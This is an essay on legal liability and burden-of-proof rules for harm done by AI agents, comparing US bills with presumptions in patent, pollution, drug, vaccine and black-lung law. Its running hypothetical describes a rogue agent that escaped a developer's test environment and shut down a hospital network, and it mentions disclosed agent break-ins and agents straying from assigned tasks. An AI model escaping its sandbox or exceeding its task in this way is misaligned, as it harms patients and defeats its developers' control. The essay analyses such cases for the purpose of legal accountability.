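Patent law has a burden shift designed for cases where the evidence is inside the defendant's premises. A company with a US patent on a way of making a chemical may suspect that a foreign factory is using it, but the finished chemical can look the same however the factory made it. Congress addressed this problem in 1988 by adding section 295 to Title 35 of the US Code.

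Under Section 295, a court presumes that a product was made by the patented process if it finds both a "substantial likelihood" that it was and that the patent owner made a reasonable effort to discover the process actually used but could not. The defendant then has to prove that the product was not made by the patented process. According to the legislative history, a substantial likelihood is more than a slight possibility but less than the preponderance a claimant would need at trial.

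The idea also exists outside America. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to have a burden-shifting rule for process patents and to take account of defendants' interest in protecting their manufacturing secrets.

A legislature could adapt section 295 to AI by shifting the burden when a court finds:

1. a substantial likelihood that the developer trained, tested or ran the model in the way the claimant alleges; and
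2. that the claimant made a reasonable effort to establish this from the developer's records and was unable to.

The hospital claimants might allege that the developer ran the agent with an open internet connection, or never tested whether it could escape. To meet the first condition, they would need evidence about this developer, such as traces that point to one of its test servers. Evidence that another company once left a connection open would probably establish only a slight possibility that this developer did the same. To meet the second condition, they would have to ask for specific records before suing and accept reasonable confidentiality terms.

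This rule has an advantage over a shift that applies from the start of the case, because a developer can keep the burden from shifting by producing records that settle the question. The claimants then have to prove their allegation from those records in the ordinary way. If the developer instead produces ten million unreadable log entries, the claimants can still argue that a reasonable effort failed.

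The analogy works for the developer's own actions, because a developer can know which tests it ran just as a factory owner knows how the factory makes a chemical. But the developer may be unable to explain why a model attacked, so the analogy does not justify making the developer pay for that uncertainty. The legislature would need another justification, such as the profit the developer makes from the activity.

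A court could apply the rule to the identity of the agent, but this needs more care. Whether a factory used the patented process does not depend on what its competitors did. But if a court applied the rule to four equally likely developers, it would blame four agents for an attack by one, as it could under Europe's presumption of causation. The statute should therefore require developers who cannot clear themselves to divide the loss, preferably in proportion to risk.

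### What the American proposals would change

Congress and campaigners have focused more on the standard of liability than on the burden of proof. Few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes or how careful developers must be, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

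The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal products liability claim for AI systems. A claimant could rely on careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

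The claimant would have to prove each of these claims by a preponderance of the evidence. For careless design, that includes proving that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". *Barker* puts the corresponding burden on the manufacturer. The bill would, however, let a court infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. A product that doesn't comply with an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses.

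The bill treats financial injury as harm, so the hospital group's purely financial losses would seem to qualify. However, the section on who may sue lists government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. The group would have to argue from the definition of "claimant", which covers any person, including a corporation. The patient could sue, but the strict liability provision requires a defect at the time of sale or distribution, so it would not cover an agent that escaped from a test before release.

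Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the main federal hacking statute, which requires proof of intent. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. System cards that report hacking tests would make the developer's knowledge easy to prove, but proving that its safeguards were inadequate would remain as hard as in a negligence claim.

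At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said that if a company's recklessly made agent were to "crash a hospital ER", its makers should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his bill as upcoming, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), published the same day, reported that the senators had introduced it.

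A discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would hold developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of the draft on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Both hospital claimants are third parties.

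In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offered state legislatures two model bills. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act), would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Claimants would not have to prove a defect, a requirement the institute calls "a significant hurdle" in product liability claims (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

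The ARCH Act covers at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, property damage of more than $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital claimants would have to rely on the infrastructure category, and might succeed if the shutdown had a debilitating effect on public health in the state. The casualty thresholds can be met cumulatively, by counting all the deaths and injuries a developer's models caused over twelve months, but a bereaved family might then have to prove that the same developer's models caused 99 other deaths.

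The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would still require a defect but would establish that a frontier model is a product. It would also shift the burden of proof when a developer blames somebody else's changes to its model. The developer would have to prove both that the changes were substantial and that they caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model) would not count, nor would changes the developer should have known its release would enable.

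The product liability bill would also require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behaviour for at least six years after release or deployment. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference about the factors that bear on a defect. That would help the patient show that the model's monitoring was inadequate, but the bill would not let the court infer from the missing logs whose agent had entered the hospital.

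| Proposal | What it removes | What it moves to the developer | What the claimant must still prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, in claims over dangerous defects | Nothing, though the court may infer a defect | Defect or carelessness; causation; whose model it was | Before the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Intent to hack | No shift announced | Poor safeguards; actual or expected knowledge; causation; whose agent it was | Announced 29 September 2026 |
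| CLAIM Act | Carelessness | No shift announced | Causation; whose agent it was | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | Carelessness and defect | Nothing | Catastrophic harm; causation; whose model it was | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Doubt about whether a model is a product | Proof of substantial alteration | Defect; causation; whose model it was | Model bill for states |

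The AI LEAD Act dates from September 2025 and, like the TRAIN Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. If it passed, it would apply to any suit filed afterwards, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Victims of the 2026 break-ins could then use it if their claims met its other conditions.

### What strict liability leaves unproved

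Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove attribution (that the agent was this developer's) and causation (that it did the damage). Suppose a court is certain that whoever ran the agent was careless, but thinks there is a 40% chance that this developer ran it. Changing from negligence to strict liability doesn't help the hospital claimants, because the court already accepts that there was carelessness.

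The ARCH Act would also partly solve the problem of identifying the right defendant. If one developer builds an agent by modifying another's model, both could be liable for the whole loss and would have to divide it between themselves. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a model maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised an agent and its user may all share responsibility. The ARCH Act exempts the cloud provider and ordinary users, which leaves fewer possible defendants. But it covers only companies that contributed to the model that did the harm. If the harm could have come from any of three rivals' similar agents, the claimants would still have to identify the right developer.

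Strict liability also creates weaker incentives when no one can identify the agent. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to limit how often it engages in a dangerous activity. Suppose each carefully managed agent run has a one in 100 million chance of causing a $400 million shutdown, for an expected harm of $4 per run. Under negligence, a careful developer ignores this cost and launches runs worth only $1 to it, whereas under strict liability it would launch only those worth more than $4.

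That calculation assumes that victims can always prove whose agent did it. If they can prove this only a quarter of the time, the developer expects to pay $1 per run and will launch runs worth $2 that cost everyone else $4. Shifting the burden of proof on attribution would restore some of the developer's incentive to avoid such runs. The ARCH Act could include a burden shift modelled on section 295. A legislature could separately presume causation, as some pollution and drug laws do.

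### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks courts can do much of what is needed by developing negligence law, which claimants can use without waiting for a court to decide whether a model is a product. For plain malfunctions, the strongest of Ramakrishnan's proposals would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

Shifting the burden brings negligence close to strict liability. A developer that cannot explain its precautions is liable under either rule. The results differ only when the developer can prove that it was careful, in which case it is not liable under Ramakrishnan's approach. This gives developers a reason to take precautions and keep evidence of them.

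One reply is that if a developer's reasonable care cannot stop agents from going rogue, as Hawthorne suggests may be the case, victims of the most advanced models may go uncompensated because nobody knows how to make those models safe. The ARCH Act uses the same reasoning to class frontier development with other abnormally dangerous activities. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the September hearing that existing tort principles were flexible enough to apply to AI, but he too urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

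Weil makes a different objection in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts in negligence cases tend to consider whether the defendant omitted a specific precaution. A jury can decide whether a developer should have closed an internet connection, but it is much less likely to decide that the developer should have spent another year on safety research or not built the model at all. Moving the burden of proof does not change this, because the developer only has to justify omitting the precautions that the claimants raise. Strict liability avoids the problem by making the developer pay for the harm and letting the developer decide which precautions are worthwhile.

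Industry standards add to the difficulty. If every frontier developer tests its agents in the same inadequate way, each can point to the others as evidence that its care was reasonable. A jury may reject that argument, since following custom is not a complete defence. But it would need an expert who can describe better methods, and many people with that expertise work for the developers.

These objections are weaker in the case of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, which a mistaken network setting made possible. A victim could argue that the mistake was careless without relying on strict liability. Ramakrishnan's approach is adequate for such accidents once the victim knows whose agent was involved.

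The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophic harm that a careful developer could not have prevented, because sparing the developer leaves the whole loss with people who had no say in the risk. A legislature could reasonably keep negligence with a shifted burden for ordinary claims and adopt strict liability for harm above a catastrophic threshold. Both regimes would need a rule on attribution.

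## Presuming causation in pollution, drug and vaccine cases

Causation is hardest to prove when nobody can observe it. For example, a tumour caused by a chemical usually looks the same as one that would have grown anyway. Claimants in such cases rely on statistics, and several legislatures have created presumptions of causation to help them.

### Proof by probability

Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deals with general causation, not specific causation (Green, Freedman and Gordis, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, 2011). Courts still use its results to decide individual claims, by looking at the relative risk, which is the risk of disease among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not.

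Suppose 2 in every 1,000 attempted attacks on hospital networks succeed without a certain AI model, and 5 in 1,000 succeed when the attacker has access to it. The relative risk is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. Of every five successful attacks with the model, two would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that the model made the difference in any one of them is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

In general, let *r*₀ be the risk without exposure, *r*₁ the risk with it, and *RR* the relative risk, *r*₁ ÷ *r*₀. The share of exposed cases that would not have happened otherwise is

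(*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁ = 1 − *r*₀ ÷ *r*₁ = 1 − 1 ÷ *RR*.

An American civil claimant needs a probability above 50%, which this formula gives only if the relative risk is above 2. Many courts therefore ask for a doubled risk when a claimant relies on statistics alone. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence lawyer's collection of decisions on the point, includes several about silicone breast implants. The test can be harsh, because a company that nearly doubled its customers' risk could owe them nothing if a relative risk of 1.9 gives a probability of 47%.

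The formula also depends on assumptions that may be false. One is that attackers who use the model are otherwise similar to those who don't. If skilled attackers are more likely to choose the model, some of their extra success is due to their skill. If they would have succeeded in 3 of 1,000 attempts without it, the relative risk is only about 1.7, and the probability falls to 40%. Another assumption is that the case in court resembles the average case in the data. If the attacker's transcript shows that the model found the flaw the attacker used to get in, 60% is probably too low.

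Another assumption is that exposure causes additional injuries and does not just bring them forward. Suppose a dust causes workers to develop a disease at 60 instead of 70. Over a lifetime, exposed and unexposed workers fall ill equally often, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although every exposed patient lost ten healthy years. Green and colleagues treat such cases as a reason to distrust the doubling test. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate the relative risk within specific periods after exposure. That works for a disease with thousands of patients but is much harder for attacks, where a model might help a group carry out in 2027 an attack it would otherwise have managed in 2030.

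Access to a model may also lead more people to attempt attacks. If access raises the success rate and also doubles the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, successful attacks rise from 2 to 10, and the model accounts for 80% of them instead of 60%. A study that measured only the success rate would understate the model's share.

For rare catastrophes, nobody has the figures to put into the formula. Victims seldom report failed attacks, so the number of attempts is unknown, and developers replace their models so often that any measured rate may describe an old version. Even the rate of attacks without frontier models would be a guess. Suppose that attacks on a certain scale would happen about once in 20 years without those models, and that one happens in the first year after a release. The estimated relative risk is 20, but because it rests on a single event, a standard 95% confidence interval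 runs from about 0.5 to 111, and the probability of causation could be anything from zero to 99%.

Experts could offer an opinion instead, but according to guidance from the National Academies, scientists' views on causation may depend on the consequences of being wrong. A scientist may reasonably call a substance toxic out of caution. Similarly, a safety researcher may think a model too dangerous to release without concluding that it probably caused a particular attack.

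The patient in the hospital case also has to show that the delayed operation caused the lasting injury. Statistics are more useful here because hospitals have treated many patients whose operations were late. If 4% of patients suffer this injury after an on-time operation and 10% after a nine-day delay, the relative risk is again 2.5. If the second figure were 7%, the relative risk would be 1.75, and the patient would need other evidence.

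### Testing the water before drilling

Pennsylvania's presumption against gas drillers relies on distance and timing rather than statistics. A family that finds methane in its water well cannot easily prove where the gas came from, because methane also reaches groundwater naturally. The state's 2012 Oil and Gas Act, as quoted by the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection, therefore presumes in some cases that the operator of an "unconventional" well, such as a shale gas well, polluted a water supply. The presumption applies if the supply is within 2,500 feet of the well and the pollution occurred within 12 months of drilling or later work on the well. For conventional wells the limits are 1,000 feet and six months, which applied to all wells under the previous law.

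An operator can rebut the presumption by showing that the case falls outside its distance or time limits, or that something else caused the pollution. It can also show that the water was already polluted, but only with a survey taken before drilling. Under the Pennsylvania Code, an operator that "wishes to preserve its defense" of prior pollution must carry out this survey. A landowner's refusal to allow the survey is also a defence. The earlier statute, *58 Pa. Stat. § 601.208*, required the operator to "affirmatively prove" one of these defences, so one plausible witness would not have been enough.

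By 2011 Pennsylvania's presumption had led gas companies to pay for extensive sampling of private water supplies before they drilled. They might have done some of this anyway to protect themselves in ordinary lawsuits, and nobody seems to have compared Pennsylvania with a state that had no such rule. But the sampling produced evidence that would not otherwise have existed, and it protected drillers as well as their neighbours. Researchers who tested 48 water wells before and after nearby drilling found no statistically significant rise in methane. Without the earlier samples, some of those drillers could have been blamed for gas that was already there.

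No one has published a count of how many families obtained clean water or compensation because of the presumption, so its effect on outcomes is unknown.

### Two German presumptions

Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 uses a more flexible trigger than distance or time. The Act makes operators of listed plants, such as power stations and chemical works, strictly liable for injuries and property damage that their emissions cause through air, water or soil. Under section 6, if a plant was capable of causing the damage in the circumstances of the case, the court presumes that it did. The court considers how the plant was running, what it released and in what concentration, the weather, and the time, place and nature of the damage. A farmer whose trees died would have to show that the plant emitted a chemical that could have killed them and that the wind could have carried it to them.

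Exceptions make this presumption much narrower. It does not apply if the operator ran the plant properly, meaning it met its special operating duties (mostly permit conditions) and had no breakdown. If the law prescribes checks on those duties, and the checks showed no breach at the relevant time, the court presumes that the operator complied. Without the presumption of causation, the farmer has to prove causation in the ordinary way, even though a plant can do damage while complying with its permit.

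Section 7 also removes the presumption if some other circumstance could have caused the damage, such as a drought that could have killed the trees. Another listed plant does not count, so two factories cannot each defeat the presumption by blaming the other.

Sections 8 and 9 give the farmer rights to information. If facts suggest that a plant caused the damage, the farmer can require the operator to state what equipment and substances it used, what it released, and which special duties applied. The farmer can also request information from the authorities that licensed or supervise the plant, which is valuable because they may hold information that the operator does not want to disclose. Both rights have exceptions for certain secrets.

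*Laws of environmental liability, harm and criminal actions*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), argues that properly designed liability gives companies an economic incentive to prevent harm. The economic model in *Enforcement of environmental liability in the case of uncertain causality and asymmetric information* suggests that this Act falls short, because a conditional presumption "cannot ensure optimal precaution" when courts cannot fully observe a company's precautions. That result is theoretical, and no study seems to have measured whether the presumption made German plants safer or helped their neighbours win more often.

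German drug law has a similar rule. Section 84 of the Medicines Act makes a manufacturer liable if its medicine, used as intended, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable, or if its labelling or instructions did not reflect what medical science knew. Since 2002 the court has had to presume causation if the medicine was capable of causing the injury in the particular case. To decide that, it looks at the dose, how long the patient took the medicine, when the symptoms began, and the patient's health.

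This presumption also does not apply if another circumstance could have caused the injury, although a second medicine normally does not count as such a circumstance. Suppose a painkiller triples the risk of a heart attack. The formula gives a 67% chance that it caused a given user's heart attack. If that user also had high blood pressure that could have caused the attack, the presumption no longer applies, although the painkiller may still be the likelier cause. The exception therefore disadvantages older and sicker patients most, since they take the most medicines. No figures appear to exist on how often claims under section 84 succeed.

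### What the claimant must show first

China's rule appears much stronger. Under Article 1230 of its Civil Code, a polluter must prove that its conduct did not cause the claimant's harm. An earlier statute had contained a similar provision since 2010. *Procedures and Evidence*, from BIICL, a London institute of comparative law, examined how 17 countries handle proof in climate-related cases and identified China as the exception to the general principle that whoever asserts a fact must prove it.

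How much reversing the burden of proof helps a claimant depends on what the claimant must show first. *Adjudicating environmental tort cases in China* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2018) examined 513 decisions and found that courts usually referred to the law on reversing the burden. But Chinese courts have applied that law in very different ways. Some required the claimant to prove only that the defendant was polluting. Others required preliminary evidence that the pollution had more likely than not caused the harm, or even direct evidence that it had, and a claimant with such evidence would win without any reversal.

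A duck farmer in Guizhou province unsuccessfully sued three upstream companies after his ducks died in large numbers and tests found cyanide in their livers. According to InforMEA's *Zeng Lingjun v. Guiyang Shuanghui Iron Steel Co. Ltd* (2011), the court held that the reversed burden did not excuse him from first proving a preliminary causal link, and that he had not done so.

Such cases are not unusual. In an empirical study of environmental health litigation, Sun and Sun (2020) found that victims' heavy burden of proof had made the courts ineffective at protecting them. Some victims never got a hearing. A Chinese lawyer writing for Dialogue Earth spent three years trying to persuade a court in Hunan to hear a case against a mining company, and believed the court was afraid of encouraging more claims. None of these accounts reliably shows how often the reversed burden changes who wins, but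 they suggest that a judge who is reluctant to apply it can ask the claimant for more proof at the start.

In *W v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the EU Court of Justice had to decide how little a claimant could prove and still succeed. A Frenchman known as Mr W had three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His first symptoms of multiple sclerosis appeared that August, and he died in 2011. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. His family relied on the timing, his previous good health, the absence of the disease in his family, and reports of other patients who had fallen ill after the vaccine.

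The Court held that a judge may infer both a defect and causation from facts like these if they are serious, specific and consistent enough to make the vaccine the most plausible explanation. It also held that a national rule could not demand proof from medical research, because that would make some claims impossible.

But the Court also rejected automatic presumptions. A country could not treat causation as proved whenever certain listed facts were present, even if the manufacturer could rebut the presumption. Such a rule would have shifted the burden of proof, which the directive then in force placed on the claimant. Judges had to weigh the evidence in each case. The ruling did not help the family, because France's highest civil court rejected their appeal that October.

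The revised directive changes this by requiring certain presumptions, but it generally bars member states from adding others for claims brought under it. A country that wanted judges to presume causation whenever an AI agent had entered a damaged network would have to put that rule in its negligence law instead.

### Fifteen years in a coal mine

The American black lung programme is better evidence of what a presumption changes, because Congress has created, repealed and restored the same one. The programme pays miners totally disabled by coal dust. Normally a miner must prove that he has black lung, that it came from mining, and that it contributed substantially to his disability. Smoking can cause similar breathing problems, so doctors often disagree about the cause.

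In 1972, Congress created a presumption for coal miners who worked underground for at least 15 years and have a totally disabling lung impairment. The law presumes that black lung disease caused the impairment. According to the statute, as quoted in a federal court opinion on FindLaw, this can be rebutted only by showing that the miner does not have the disease or that the impairment did not arise from work in a coal mine. Miners who worked above ground can also use the presumption if their conditions were similar. Under the Department of Labor's *Regulations Implementing the Byrd Amendments to the Black Lung Benefits Act* (2013), they must show that their work regularly exposed them to coal dust, but they don't have to compare the two kinds of mine.

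In 1981 Congress repealed the presumption for new claims. Government auditors were then dissatisfied with the evidence behind many awards, and GAO (1982), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office, called for better medical evidence and clearer guidance on how to rebut the presumptions. Congress restored the 15-year presumption in March 2010 for claims filed after January 2005 that were still open.

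The figures below combine annual results from the Department of Labor's *Division of Coal Mine Workers' Compensation (DCMWC)*. They cover only decisions on the merits, so they exclude claims that miners withdrew or abandoned.

| Fiscal years | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 1,561 | 6,368 | 19.7% |
| 2011–2014 | 2,747 | 10,888 | 20.1% |
| 2015–2019 | 5,862 | 13,300 | 30.6% |
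| 2020–2025 | 5,180 | 11,465 | 31.1% |

The approval rate hardly changed for four years and then rose by half. The presumption may still have had an effect in the early years. Approvals rose from 509 in 2010 to 755 in 2011, while the number of claims the department decided rose from 3,709 to 6,181. The presumption may have encouraged miners with weaker evidence to apply, which would hold the rate down even as more miners won.

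The later rise is also hard to interpret, because sicker miners should win more often under any rule, and GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) notes that the most severe form of the disease has become more common in recent years. A better test would compare miners who had worked just over 15 years with those who had worked just under 15, but the published figures do not separate them. The presumption probably helped, but these data cannot show by how much.

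Even with the presumption, miners' claims could take years to resolve. GAO examined almost 53,000 claims filed after 2012. The department initially approved 11% of them, and miners withdrew 44%. Of the approvals, 40% were appealed, usually by mining companies or their insurers. Claims that reached an administrative judge took a median of 3.4 years from filing to the judge's decision. Most of the appealed awards stood, but miners in all six of GAO's focus groups believed that companies were waiting for them to die or give up. An AI developer facing a $400 million claim would have at least as much reason to contest every point.

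### The Vaccine Injury Table

In 1986 Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines, because it feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market. The fund's Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which symptoms must appear. Under the original table, according to GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (1999), if a child developed a seizure disorder within three days of a whooping cough vaccine, the law presumed that the vaccine was responsible, and the government had to prove that something else had caused it.

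People whose injuries are not on the Table, or whose symptoms began too late, must prove causation themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), they can do this with a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

My Vaccine Lawyer's *The Vaccine Injury Table* reports that more than 70% of Table claims won compensation in 2023, compared with fewer than 30% of other claims. The law firm's page credits these figures to the agency that runs the programme but does not explain how it counted. Even exact figures would not measure the presumption's effect. Injuries are on the Table partly because the evidence linking them to vaccines is good, so many Table claims would have succeeded without the presumption. Many awards are also settlements,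 in which the government pays without accepting that the vaccine was responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service, settlements are especially common for Table injuries.

About half of all awards in the programme's first decade were for neurological injuries that the health department removed from the Table in 1995 and 1997. GAO expected the changes to make compensation harder to get for more people than they helped, because claimants with those injuries would again bear the burden of proof. It did not conclude that the removals were scientifically wrong, but found that the department had no clear and consistent method for choosing what to list.

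The Institute of Medicine reviewed 75 possible links between vaccines and injuries and found that the evidence could neither prove nor disprove two-thirds of them, so whoever writes the list of presumed injuries decides many cases in advance. The department has since kept changing the list. It added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017, removed them in a rule published in January 2021, and later withdrew that rule.

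Mistakes also do less harm under this system than in a lawsuit. A 75-cent tax on each dose finances the fund, and an award involves no finding that a manufacturer sold a dangerous product. If the Table is too generous, every buyer of vaccines pays slightly more. A presumption that made one AI developer liable for hundreds of millions of dollars would need a stronger factual basis.

### Warnings that nobody gave

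A different gap in the evidence arises when a company fails to warn of a danger. The claimant has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, which means proving what somebody would have done if warned. If the injured person has died, there may be no evidence of that. Many American states fill this gap with the heeding presumption, under which the court assumes that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning.

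New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted the presumption that a plaintiff would have heeded an adequate warning in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), which involved a man exposed to asbestos while working around ships. The court wanted to encourage manufacturers to warn and to spare jurors from speculating. The presumption shifts only the burden of production, so the manufacturer can rebut it with evidence that the worker would have ignored a warning.

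With prescription drugs, the manufacturer normally owes its warning to the doctor. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow claimed that Pfizer should have warned that its antidepressant Zoloft could increase the risk of suicide. The federal judge, applying California law, declined to adopt the presumption. She lost because her husband's doctor had not relied on Pfizer's written warnings when prescribing the drug, so she could not show that a stronger warning would have changed anything. The doctor's testimony might well have defeated her claim even with the presumption. No study seems to have measured how often the presumption changes a verdict.

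This presumption could help the family in the epilepsy medication suit against OpenAI. They would argue that ChatGPT should have warned of the danger of stopping the medication, and the court would presume that a user would have taken that warning seriously. The transcript might show whether this user would have done so. If the user had ignored a clear warning from ChatGPT earlier in the conversation, OpenAI would have better evidence to rebut the presumption than most manufacturers get.

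The presumption rests on the idea that people want to avoid harm to themselves and those around them, so it does not extend to criminals. A warning that a model could help shut down hospitals would not deter someone who wanted to shut one down. In the hospital case, the presumption could apply only to a customer running the agent, who might have restricted the agent's access if the developer had disclosed that it sometimes strayed from its assigned task.

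### What carries over to AI

Coal miners can prove their exposure with employment records, and vaccinated children can prove theirs with medical records, whether or not the exposure harmed them. The hospital claimants cannot prove exposure. Even if a court presumed that an agent caused the damage, they, like Sindell, would still not know whom to sue.

Chatbot claims are a better fit. The user's account records the exposure, often word for word, and with so many users the same kind of injury may recur. Developers hold most of the data, but researchers could eventually estimate relative risks. They would need to account for the possibility that people in distress use chatbots more than others do, which would make suicide more common among heavy users even if no chatbot had ever contributed to one.

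If good studies accumulated, a regulator could publish something like the Vaccine Injury Table. It could, for example, presume causation when a user is injured within days of following specific medical instructions from a chatbot. Drug regulators can write such rules partly because companies must run trials before selling a medicine. A chatbot regulator would have to start with much less evidence and revise its table often.

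For agents, Germany's test of capability looks more promising than a list because it does not require statistics or an explanation of the agent's motives. Once the logs linked an agent to the hospital's network, a court could ask whether tests of that version had shown the necessary hacking skill, and whether the timing and commands fitted the damage. If so, the court would presume that the agent caused the shutdown. But a legislature should not copy the German exceptions. A human hacker could also have shut down the hospital, so the presumption would almost never apply if it ended whenever another cause was possible.

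None of this would help the victims of a first catastrophe much. Suppose a group uses a model's help to spread a dangerous virus. There would be no data from earlier victims, and the parties would dispute whether the group could have succeeded without the model. A court might be able to settle that from logs if they showed that the model supplied a step the group had failed at for months. Otherwise it would have only general evidence about how much models help.

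Pennsylvania's method could lead developers to produce that evidence in advance. A statute could let a developer argue that its model made no difference only if the developer had measured the difference before release, in trials that randomly give some volunteers the model and others ordinary internet access. Random assignment would address the problem of skilled attackers choosing the model. The results would be a rough guide, because the trials would have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task and the volunteers would not be terrorists.

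Courts would also have to interpret such trials carefully. Suppose a trial finds that a model makes people 1.5 times as likely to complete one step of an attack. The formula gives a probability of 33%, and the claim fails. But if the attack has four such steps, and the model helps equally with each, the chance of completing all four rises to about five times what it was (1.5⁴). The probability that the model made the difference is then about 80%. Testing only one step could therefore produce evidence that appeared to clear the developer, so the statute should require trials of the whole sequence where that is safe, and otherwise of every step that can be tested safely.

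## One case decided under each rule

Suppose the hospital patient sues the developer for negligence in an American state court. The hospital traced the attack to a server that the developer shared with one other company, and each company is equally likely to have launched the agent. Soon after the attack, the hospital asked the developer to preserve its records, but the developer's systems kept deleting them automatically. No connection logs or network settings survive from that week, so the court has no evidence of whose agent it was or whether the developer had sealed its test environment.

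### From complaint to verdict

Under the ordinary rule, the patient files the traces, the system card and medical evidence that the delayed operation caused the injury. The developer only has to deny the claim. There is a 50% chance that the developer launched the agent, which isn't enough, and there is no evidence about whether it was careful. If no more evidence emerges, the developer wins, probably without a trial.

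To get an adverse inference, the patient adds the hospital's letter, the date of the deletion and an account of what the records would have shown. The developer has to explain the loss, perhaps by saying that nobody passed the letter on to its engineers. According to Dropkin (2002), judges in such cases commonly tell jurors only that they "may infer" that the lost evidence was unfavourable. Even a weak inference would break the tie over whose agent it was. As with a refusal to disclose, the strength of the inference depends on how often blameless developers also lose such records. To find that the developer was careless, the jury would have to rely on the missing settings alone. If no more evidence emerges, either side could win.

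Suppose the state has a record-keeping law that attaches a presumption to each missing record. The patient shows that the traces lead to the developer's server and that the required records are gone. The court presumes that the developer's agent entered the network and that the developer had carelessly left its test environment open. If the developer offers no evidence, the patient wins. If an engineer testifies that the environment was sealed and no agent was running, presumptions of Thayer's kind disappear, and the patient loses unless the jury disbelieves the engineer and draws its own conclusions from the missing records.

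If the burden of proof shifts, the patient files the same evidence, but the engineer now has to persuade the jury. If the jurors cannot decide whether to believe the engineer's testimony, the patient wins. The developer can avoid liability by proving either that the agent belonged to the other company or that its own precautions were reasonable.

The statute would have to shift the burden on both issues. If it shifted only the burden on care, the patient would still lose, because the evidence about whose agent it was would be evenly balanced. Even with both burdens shifted, if three companies had shared the server equally, the developer could meet its burden by pointing to the two-in-three chance that the agent was another company's.

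### Errors in 100 similar claims

A rule that helps this patient will also help some patients who sue a blameless developer. To compare the two effects, suppose 100 patients bring similar claims and 60 of the claims are well founded, meaning the developer's carelessness with its own agent caused the injury. Every number in this comparison is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often such claims succeed.

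| Rule | Well-founded claims that succeed (assumed, of 60) | Unfounded claims that succeed (assumed, of 40) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 12 | 2 | 48 + 2 = 50 |
| Adverse inference | 30 | 6 | 30 + 6 = 36 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 36 | 5 | 24 + 5 = 29 |
| Burden shifting | 54 | 16 | 6 + 16 = 22 |

An error is either a well-founded claim that fails or an unfounded claim that succeeds. Nearly all errors under the ordinary rule are well-founded claims that fail. Under burden shifting, 42 of the 48 well-founded claims that the ordinary rule rejects succeed, but so do 14 more unfounded claims. Slightly fewer unfounded claims succeed under the presumption than under the inference because of a further assumption that a blameless developer can usually find a witness to remove a presumption, whereas a jury may draw an inference against anyone who has lost records.

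The ranking changes under different assumptions. The next table keeps the same success rates but assumes that only 20 of the 100 claims are well founded. The last column goes back to 60 well-founded claims but assumes that 30 of the 40 blameless developers cannot prove their case when they bear the burden.

| Rule | Errors with 60 well founded | Errors with 20 well founded | Errors with 60 well founded and 30 blameless developers unable to prove it |
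|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Adverse inference | 36 | 22 | 36 |
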